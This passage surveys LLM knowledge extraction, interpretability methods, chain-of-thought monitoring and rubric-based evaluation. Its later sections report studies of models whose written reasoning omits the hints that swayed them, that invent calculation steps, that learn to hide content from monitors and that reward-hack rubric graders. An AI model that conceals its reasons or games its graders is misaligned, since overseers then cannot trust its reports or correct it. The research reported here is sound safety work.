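The triples in GPTKB are often inconsistent. In the first version, 318,000 triples recorded someone's spouse, but only 8,000 had a matching triple in the other direction. Cyc could infer all the missing triples from a single assertion that marriage is mutual.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extraction had missed facts that the model could state. The study took 100 spouse triples from the 2025 version and asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing counterparts. The model gave the right spouse in 9 cases, no answer in 13 and an invented answer in the other 78. A model can therefore state a fact in one direction but not in the other, and more questioning may produce false entries instead of filling the gap.

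Other inconsistencies arose because the same thing appeared under different names. The first version listed the river Elbe under five slightly different names, with a length of 1,094 kilometers in three places and 1,091 in two. When Hu and colleagues counted every name as a separate entity, the euro area had 365 members. Version 2.0 merged most of the duplicates and reduced the count to 30, but the euro area has only 21 member countries. The merging also introduced errors. In a sample of 100 alternative names that the program had attached to existing entries, 9 were wrong.

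### What a model states and how it weighs things

Hu and colleagues called version 2.0 of GPTKB an approximation of the model's factual beliefs, and there is good evidence that such collections match those beliefs only loosely.

Part of the looseness is due to chance. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran the GPTKB method ten times on ancient Babylon with the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same settings. The runs produced similar numbers of named entities, about 1,670 on average, but two runs shared only about a third of their combined names. Counting near matches raised the overlap to 58 percent. Popular subjects recurred more reliably than obscure ones. With three other models, the process was still running after 96 hours. One of these models kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name, and each version counted as a new entity. The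 size of such a collection is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows.

Language models also omit much of what is documented about a subject. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted 20 models for facts about 500 subjects without asking specific questions. They compared the output with each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. No model covered more than 35 percent of the facts in these documents. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most, but the documents supported only 39 percent of its statements. GPT-5 Nano was the most accurate, with 83 percent of its statements supported, but it covered only 9 percent of the facts.

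These figures do not show that the models lack the other facts. A model that omits a politician's birthplace may give it when asked. A better prompt may recover more facts, but whoever writes it has to know what to ask for.

Triples extracted from a language model leave out how the model weighs what it knows, which is the most serious omission for oversight. Suppose someone extracts two true triples, one saying that yellow leaves are a sign of overwatering and the other that they are a sign of too little nitrogen. When an owner describes a particular fern, the model may favor one explanation, but the triples don't show how strongly, or whether a remark about fertilizer would change its answer. INTERNIST-1's profiles at least gave each finding a number, its evoking strength. A researcher could ask the model for such a number, but the reply would be another statement and might not match how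 the model judges. To test it, the researcher would have to compare it with the model's decisions on many ferns or look inside the network.

Even a plain fact can be hard to check without context. In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), the share of triples that an automatic judge marked true fell from 92.8 to 80 percent when the judge did not have the description of their subject. The project's website lets readers trace how the program decided that a particular "Munich" was the film and not the city, but it provides no evidence that the model's statements about the film are true.

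### Drafting rules for a solver to apply

Another approach is to have a language model write rules or facts and leave the reasoning to a separate program. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), Tudor, Zeng and colleagues recommended this as a simpler alternative to Cyc and its many reasoning modules. Their inference engine, s(CASP), chains backward from a question, as MYCIN's did, and its steps serve to explain its answer. The language model translates between English and the engine's logic.

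One of their examples is a chatbot that chooses what to discuss next. If the conversation is about *Titanic*, the engine can move to *Catch Me If You Can* because Leonardo DiCaprio acted in both. The language model can also supply connections, such as that *Titanic* and *The Dark Knight Rises* both have a hero who sacrifices himself for others. The engine's explanation faithfully lists the steps the engine took, but it does not show how the language model arrived at the connections it supplied.

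Companies can use the same arrangement to check a chatbot against a written policy. Chaudhri and colleagues cited Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, and described systems that translate documents into logic, test statements against it and suggest changes when a test fails. Suppose a garden shop's policy is that customers with a receipt may return plants within 30 days, except for sale items. A language model might draft this rule:

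*If the customer has a receipt, bought the plant no more than 30 days ago and did not buy it in a sale, the shop must give a refund.*

If the chatbot promises a refund for a fern from the spring sale, the solver can report that the promise does not follow and name the condition that failed. It will do so every time, which is an advantage over using a second language model to check the promise.

But the policy doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, and the language model's rule counts them from the purchase. If the shop meant the delivery date, the solver will reject valid returns even though every step of its reasoning is correct. A reviewer who knows the shop can find this mistake by reading the rule. The chatbot's conversations need translating too, and if a model doesn't translate "I got it in the clearance" as a sale, the solver will receive a false fact. An employee only has to review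 the shop's rules once, but there are too many conversations for anyone to review every translation.

Chaudhri and colleagues insisted that people must validate and refine what the model drafts, but gave no figures for how often the drafts are wrong. As a rough estimate, if a model drafted rules as accurately as GPT-5.1 stated facts, 94.5 percent would be right. A policy with 40 rules would then contain about two mistakes on average and have only a 10 percent chance of containing none, assuming the mistakes were independent. The real rate might be better, because the model has the document in front of it, or worse, because a rule has more parts than a triple. The model would have to get 99.9 percent of the rules right to have a 96 percent chance of a faultless draft.

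Tudor and colleagues pointed out that the s(CASP) solver lets people specify combinations of conclusions that must never occur together, so it can help with review by detecting some conflicts that XCON's maintainers had to notice for themselves. It cannot detect a rule that misstates the policy but is consistent with the other rules.

### The 2025 call for a successor to Cyc

More than 50 researchers met at a 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to discuss what kind of shared knowledge resource AI still needs. Chaudhri wrote up the results with colleagues including Kenneth Forbus, whose group had built on OpenCyc, and Denny Vrandečić, a founder of the public knowledge base Wikidata.

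They began with a question Lenat had left open in 1995, which was how far users would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked everyday common sense. They thought researchers had still not conclusively settled it, but acknowledged great progress on many of the uses Lenat had planned for Cyc, including translation, grammar correction and speech understanding. For those tasks, it is now fairly clear that users got very far without anyone writing common sense down.

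Their better argument is that some uses require knowledge people can trust. In calculating income tax, for instance, the rules already exist, mistakes are costly, and a taxpayer may need to know which rule applied. Fact-checkers need a source that they don't have to check in turn. Robot builders now write the everyday knowledge for each project from scratch. The group also argued that people easily beat chatbots at arithmetic, but this claim relied on a 2023 study of ChatGPT and did not describe even the models of 2025 well. The "overwhelming consensus" they reported in favor of a curated resource is not strong evidence, because people who attend such a workshop are likely to want one.

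The proposal is designed to avoid Cyc's mistakes. The resource would be open-source under a permissive license, and a nonprofit foundation would create or manage it. Programmers could install a module of knowledge as easily as any other software package. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it holds. Contributors could use different logical languages, and the collection would be organized around tasks that people want done, so that outsiders could test whether it helped.

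Chaudhri and colleagues did not estimate how much labor this would take. They expected language models to do much of the drafting and people to check the results. Drafting is becoming easier, but fewer people are learning to read the logic well enough to find its mistakes. Chaudhri and colleagues reported that universities were advertising fewer positions in knowledge representation and attracting fewer students to it, and they worried that nobody would replace the current teachers when they retired.

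## Extracting reasons from trained networks, 1990s to today

A language model can draft rules for a garden shop, but those rules do not show how the model decides whether a fern is overwatered. A trained network is like a typist who can find every key but cannot draw the keyboard. It is much easier to study than a typist, because researchers can run a network on a million cases, record every number it computes, and change one of those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

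### Questioning a network for rules

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, a program that runs cases through a trained network and builds a decision tree from the network's classifications. ID3 could use only the cases in its table. If a table has 400 plants and each question splits them evenly, only about 12 plants are left on each branch after five questions, which is little evidence for choosing a sixth. TREPAN can generate more plants that belong on the branch and use the network to classify them. It used at least 1,000 cases, real or generated, to choose each question.

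A question in TREPAN's tree could also combine several conditions, as in "Do at least two of these three hold: yellow leaves, wet soil, no drainage hole?" TREPAN chose where to add the next question by estimating how many cases reached each branch and how often the tree disagreed with the network there. Suppose 40 percent of plants reach one branch and the tree disagrees on 10 percent of them, while 10 percent reach another and it disagrees on 30 percent. The disagreements on the first branch make up 4 percent of all plants and those on the second make up 3 percent, so TREPAN extends the first.

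Craven and Shavlik distinguished a tree's accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right, from its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the network.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data alone | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites that switch on genes) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
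| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were only 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, and they were small. For protein-coding DNA, the tree had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 in the tree learned from the data alone. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for readability because readability is hard to measure. But size alone doesn't determine readability, since chess players could read Shapiro's nine small chess trees but not a single tree of about the same total size.

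A tree and a network with similar accuracy can also disagree often. On promoters, the tree was 3 points less accurate than the network but gave a different answer in 14.3 percent of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one of the two models was right each time they differed: the network alone in about 8.7 percent of all cases, and the tree alone in about 5.7 percent. Anyone who used this tree to explain the network's decisions would, about one time in seven, be explaining a decision the network did not make. Even when the two agree, they may reach the answer in different ways, just as "half test, half essay" matched the ratings of a tutor who looked only at handwriting.

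In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried a decision tree that could handle images. Each branching point multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. They trained the tree partly on a trained neural network's predictions, which contain more information than the correct labels. For a badly written 3, for example, the network might give a 14 percent chance that it is an 8.

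| Accuracy | Network | Tree trained with the network's help | Tree trained on the data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| Capital letters | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |

The network's help clearly improved the trees, but they still made more than four times as many mistakes as the networks. On digits, the tree reached each answer through eight branching points, so explaining an answer means inspecting eight sets of pixel weights. Some sets are easy to interpret. In a smaller tree, one that separated 3s from 8s responded to the strokes that would close the gaps in a 3. The tree could gain a little accuracy by averaging over all its endpoints instead of following the most likely path, but then an explanation would involve all 255 branching points.

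Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree in place of the network. The explanation is then faithful because it describes the program that made the decision, but the tree makes more mistakes than the network. If people keep the network for its accuracy and show the tree to a reviewer, the explanation describes a different program from the one that made the decision.

### Finding concepts in the activity of neurons

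Frosst and Hinton thought it wise to give up trying to understand a network through its individual hidden units, or neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent three facts about a plant. It could represent wet soil as (1, 0), a cold room as (0, 1) and yellow leaves as (0.7, 0.7), where each number is the activity of one neuron. Each neuron then responds to yellow leaves and to one other fact, so neither has a single meaning.

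A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate concepts, which researchers call features. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activity of its neurons at one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each recorded pattern as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt pattern and the total strength of the features it uses.
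3. Find the passages in which each feature is most active, and give the feature a label that fits them.
4. Turn the feature up or down in the original model and see whether its output changes as the label suggests.

The penalty on total strength keeps the descriptions simple. In the plant network, activity of (0.7, 0.7) could mean yellow leaves at a strength of 1, or wet soil and a cold room at 0.7 each. The total strength is 1 for the first description and 1.4 for the second, so the autoencoder uses the first. That description will be wrong if the plant is actually in fairly damp soil and a fairly cool room.

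In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had 34 million features. One was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it in any of several languages. The model's replies identified it as the bridge when the researchers turned this feature up far beyond its normal range.

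About 65 percent of the features on the list were never active in a large sample of text, which leaves roughly 12 million that were. The list was also incomplete, since the model could name all the boroughs of London but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. The model must represent the other boroughs somehow, so a reviewer cannot conclude that a model lacks a concept just because nobody has found a feature for it.

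Labeling features is itself a knowledge acquisition bottleneck. If a person needed one minute for each of 12 million features, labeling one layer of one model would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 person-years, slightly more than the labor spent on Cyc in its first decade.

Researchers have therefore turned the labeling over to language models. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activity, the higher the explanation's score. This is a useful test because an explanation that merely sounds plausible will produce poor predictions. Of 307,200 neurons, only a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, where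 1 is perfect. Features from sparse autoencoders are easier to describe than neurons. But even a perfect explanation of a feature only describes when it is active. Explaining a model's answer also requires knowing how the model used the feature.

### Tracing a single answer

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues linked features into an account of how a model reaches one particular answer. They first trained a replacement for the parts of the model that process information at each word, but kept the model's attention, which moves information between words. Each feature in the replacement reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one.

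The replacement alone is a rough copy. The largest one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore measured each difference between the two and added it to the copy as an error term, which made the outputs match exactly. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. If a feature for Dallas has an activity of 2, and its connection to a feature for Texas has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.

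The resulting graph can have millions of links, even for a short prompt. A program removes the parts that matter least, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing 20 percent of the behavior the graph explains. People then label what remains, often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and group similar features.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test this path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path was only part of the mechanism.

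One of their medical examples resembles a consultation with MYCIN. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model had to ask about one other symptom and chose disturbed vision. According to the graph, these details had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The pregnancy contributed most, followed by her blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model asked about poor appetite instead, which fits a bile duct problem.

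The graph comes closer to the model's own weighing of evidence than a list of extracted facts does, because it includes how strongly each finding counted for this patient. It shows less clearly why the model asks a particular question. In another case, involving a man with swollen ankles and gradually worsening shortness of breath, the model asked about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model chose the question because it separates two possible diagnoses or was influenced by the fact that one of them can be immediately fatal. MYCIN's certainty factors had mixed likelihood and danger in a similar way.

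Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the work takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. If that means three hours, and failures take as long as successes, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours. Cyc's staff could have entered about 100 assertions in that time, and Cyc could have reused each one, whereas a graph explains one answer to one prompt.

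Even the successful graphs leave much of the computation unexplained. They contain error terms that nobody can interpret, and because the method takes attention as given, they show what information moves from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group" after supplying the N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspected it had acted mainly through attention.

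The replacement model may also reach the right answer through different steps from the original. Suppose the original model infers from a plant's name that it comes from a bog, and from this that it tolerates wet soil. A feature that detects the name can contribute to any later layer, so the replacement could connect the name directly to tolerance of wet soil and skip the bog. A reviewer would then conclude that the original had memorized a fact about one plant, when it had applied a general rule about bogs. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that indirect steps in a graph might not exist in the original model, and they gave the most weight to experiments that changed that model's output.

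Anthropic (2025) released a version of these tools for models whose weights anyone can download. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work. Wider use makes mistaken graphs easier to catch, because other groups can repeat the experiments, but people still have to interpret each graph.

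### Asking the model how it did it

Asking the model for its reasons would take much less work. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with the sum 36 + 59, after tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at 95. The model works along two paths at once. One adds roughly 36 to roughly 60 and gets a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

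When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same features as before, and nothing in it corresponded to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process that doesn't teach it to describe its own method. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had similarly given the kind of reason people usually give for choosing stockings.

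The model's explanation is hard to recognize as false because it describes a correct method that leads to the correct answer. It would still mislead someone who wanted to know when the model might fail. A person who carries digits makes mistakes by forgetting the 1, whereas the model would go wrong if its rough estimate slipped from 92 to 88, because the nearest number ending in 5 would then be 85.

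The explanation also does not show where else the model uses the same method. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

One sum is little evidence about self-reports in general, and testing them properly requires knowing the right answer in advance. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between pairs of options, such as two apartments, according to weights the researchers had drawn at random. Natural light might count strongly in an apartment's favor and high ceilings slightly against it. The training data included examples of choices but not the weights.

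The researchers then asked each model how much importance it gave to every attribute. The answers were far from perfect, but they matched the trained weights much better than chance. Further training in reporting the weights for some kinds of choice made the models' reports more accurate for other kinds. This is a strong test because the weights were random. A model trained to count high ceilings against an apartment, for example, could not report that weight correctly by describing what a sensible buyer wants.

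The two results are compatible because Plunkett and colleagues' models reported *what* their choices depended on, while the model asked about the sum had to explain *how* it had computed the answer. A model could correctly report that natural light matters four times as much as quiet without being able to describe accurately the steps that combine them. For many purposes an overseer mainly needs the first kind of report. For example, a bank that wants to know whether a model counts an applicant's address against them does not need to know how the model does the arithmetic.

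But the bank would still have to test the report against the model's decisions by changing only the address. The researchers had also named the experiment's attributes in advance. If a model relies on something nobody thought to ask about, such as the length of the application, questions about income and address will not reveal it.

### Reasoning that models write before they answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud more than explaining afterwards, because the model can use what it has written to work out the next step. Ericsson and Simon's distinction between the two suggests that a chain of thought should be better evidence than a later explanation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered monitoring it a promising, though imperfect and possibly fragile,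 way to look for signs of intended misbehavior.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

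In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn a high score by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this on more than 99 percent of prompts. In five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

A chain of thought can be sensible and relevant yet omit the decisive reason, which is a serious problem for oversight. However, the hints in these experiments were easy to use, because a model can copy an answer from the prompt without writing anything down. A long problem may require it to write down the intermediate steps, so visible reasoning should be most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without it.

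Circuit tracing partly supports this. Anthropic reported that when Claude computed the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote out matched the features active inside it. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward and invented intermediate steps that would lead to it. A model's written reasoning is thus most useful as evidence when the problem is too hard to solve without writing out steps but still within the model's ability.

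### Hard problems without visible steps

AI models need written steps for fewer problems than they used to. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. An overseer who reads the chain of thought may therefore find nothing in it about a problem that would have taken a model pages of working a year or two ago.

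Human experts, too, stop reporting steps that practice has made automatic. Language models' improved ability to reason without visible steps seems to come largely from better basic training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without visible steps when their perplexity is lower, and that some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 is like choosing among four equally likely options. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence of the link and called on all leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

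This makes the trend hard to avoid, because the first stage of training is meant to make models predict text well. A laboratory could reject a particular design change, but it would be unlikely to train a worse model so that people could follow its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Visible reasoning is also weaker evidence if a model can choose what to put in it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that models had little such control, which it considered reassuring. The company's November study found that two common training methods, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results) and training on text written by other models, can increase this control. By December, AISI had found recent models better at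 leaving out whatever the researchers told them to omit, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would hide something unprompted.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

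Training may be able to reverse part of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) described an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measured this as mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer. Suppose the garden shop's chatbot grants half of all refund requests. A reader who knows only this rate has one bit of uncertainty about the next decision. Reading the reasoning removes the whole bit if it always makes the decision predictable, and none of it if the reasoning is the same before a yes as before a no.

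They tried this on three models whose reasoning other training had made less useful, for example by compressing it or by rewarding the model for getting past a monitor. The reasoning became more useful in all three, and also in models that nobody had degraded. The method doesn't require people to label examples as honest or dishonest, which saves a lot of work.

But reasoning can help a reader predict a decision without giving the reason for it. If the chatbot writes "I will refuse this refund" and then refuses it, the sentence removes the full bit of uncertainty without mentioning the receipt, the date or the sale. The chatbot could also write that the customer has no receipt whenever it refuses a request for some other reason. A reader would then predict every decision correctly but be wrong about why the chatbot refused. To find out whether the missing receipt mattered, someone would have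 to give the chatbot the same request with a receipt attached.

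## Written criteria and explicit world models for overseeing AI, 2020 to today

If an overseer cannot rely on a model's account of its own reasoning, people can write down what a good answer should contain and check the model's answers against that list, which researchers call a rubric. Like MYCIN's rules, a rubric puts expert judgment into words, but it is used to mark answers rather than produce them.

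### HealthBench's 48,562 criteria

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of the medical advice that language models give. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, typically 11 for each, and gave every criterion a positive or negative number of points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

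Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The reply tells the person to call an ambulance (+10).
- It asks about other symptoms (+5).
- It suggests waiting until morning (−8).

A reply that only tells the person to call an ambulance scores 10 out of 15, or 67 percent.

Physicians can't mark every reply from every new model, so GPT-4.1 does it, which makes the criteria easy to reuse. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same grader to mark 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews against 41,180 criteria.

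To test the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgments on 34 criteria that many conversations share. In most cases two physicians judged whether the same reply met the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they disagreed 22.5 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, the grader, scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Physicians answered "met" 77 percent of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77 percent of their judgments but score only 0.44.

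OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, between 55 and 75 percent of the time. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, similarly reported a score of 0.80 for its best model graders and 0.81 for a second expert. A model can therefore reasonably stand in for a second expert. But matching the experts is weak evidence that a verdict is right when the experts disagree with one another.

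Clearer wording may not resolve the disagreement. The choice of criterion explained less than 7 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They disagreed much more often when a conversation lacked information they needed, though this too explained only about 3 percent of the variation. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes rewriting the clauses on which model graders disagreed. On a set of news summaries, the graders then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts, and on HealthBench the method brought no gain.

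### What the criteria cost

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the labor behind a rubric collection in unusual detail. In China, 141 physicians wrote and reviewed 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Each case took 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 to review, for a total of about 20 person-years. That is roughly half an hour per criterion, including the time spent writing the case itself, compared with seven minutes for an average assertion in Cyc.

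Other physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group marked their answers. On average, the answers met only 10 of the 30 criteria. The cases were difficult, because the team had removed those on which three language models did well. Even so, the physicians' answers evidently differed from what experts say they want, either because the physicians left out much that they should have included or because the criteria ask for more than a competent answer contains.

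Criteria also carry local assumptions. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), Hisada, Orimo and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, where emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines differ. A language model drafted the changes, and specialists had to rewrite only 4.4 percent of the criteria from scratch. The verdict on 17.7 percent of the altered criteria differed from the verdict under a plain translation, compared with 7.3 percent when the same material was graded twice. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

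*GAPS* (2025) criticized HealthBench for writing and weighting its criteria without a clear rationale for preferring one to another and without linking them to medical evidence. Clancey had found the same omission in MYCIN's rules. *GAPS* proposed generating criteria from clinical guidelines, so that a reviewer could trace each one to its source.

### Errors that no criterion covers

Suppose the reply about chest pain also recommends 3,000 milligrams of aspirin instead of 300. It would still score 67 percent, because none of the three criteria covers the dose.

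Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had a model insert a single error in an otherwise unchanged medical reply, then marked both versions against the same rubric. Most often the two versions received the same score, even though clinicians who reviewed a sample judged about 80 percent of the time that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment.

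The team measured the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half a win. HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599, where guessing would score 0.5. They gave the original a higher score in most pairs for only 3 of the 13 kinds of error. The rubrics often covered bad advice to wait, but their writers would have had to foresee every number a reply might contain to catch wrong doses and thresholds.

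Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against search results. In tied pairs, this caught the planted error about 78 percent of the time. It also flagged claims in 55 percent of the original replies, but nobody verified how many of those claims were wrong.

### Training a model on the list

These gaps matter more when developers train a model to earn rubric points, a method that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes. The weighted score becomes the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever raises it.

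Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model this way on medical and science questions, using machine-written rubrics. A panel of three stronger models checked the grader's decisions. With a weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the newly earned medical credits early in training and 65 percent later. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

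A strong grader did not solve the problem, however. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of questions. When it judged the same answers without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
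| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Listing the facts and warnings an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The trained model produced longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physicians put 76 percent of their weight on inclusion, so their rubrics have a milder form of the same bias. The experiment doesn't prove that this bias caused the decline, and models judged overall quality.

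Researchers have begun to develop countermeasures. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader to see when a model began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder to tailor answers to the list but cannot penalize an error that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training, which can help with such errors if the repair process finds the missing criterion.

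### Lawyers who compare instead of scoring

Experts can also judge work without a list of criteria. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three versions of a document for each of 30 legal tasks, with prompts designed to make the versions differ in quality. Practicing lawyers scored documents against rubrics that other legal experts had written, and also chose the better document from pairs.

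| Method | Individual judgments that matched the intended order | Correlation with the intended order for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores | 54.2% | 0.150 |
| Comparisons | 66.9% | 0.908 |

The comparisons took less than half as long. The difference between the methods is modest for a single judgment but large for a whole task, because each task had about 50 comparisons and pooling them averaged out many mistakes. Different rubrics might have done better, and the intended order came from the prompts, not from court outcomes. The result is still good evidence that these lawyers recognized quality that the written criteria did not capture.

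But a preference doesn't show the reasons behind it. Someone who learns that lawyers preferred one brief to another can't tell whether they responded to its argument or its length. Rubrics let a reviewer dispute each point, but they leave out part of what the expert sees.

### Anthropic's choice between rules and judgment

Developers face a similar choice when they write down how a model should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude. It sets out two approaches: have the model follow clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivate good judgment and values that it can apply in context.

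Anthropic acknowledged that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and that they make violations easier to identify and the model harder to talk into bad behavior. But rules can't anticipate every situation, so the company generally chose to rely on judgment and tried to explain the rules it kept. It also worried that a rigid rule could teach a model unintended lessons. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

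Fortune (2026) described this as a move away from simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Anthropic kept a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, because it thought predictability mattered more than flexibility in those cases.

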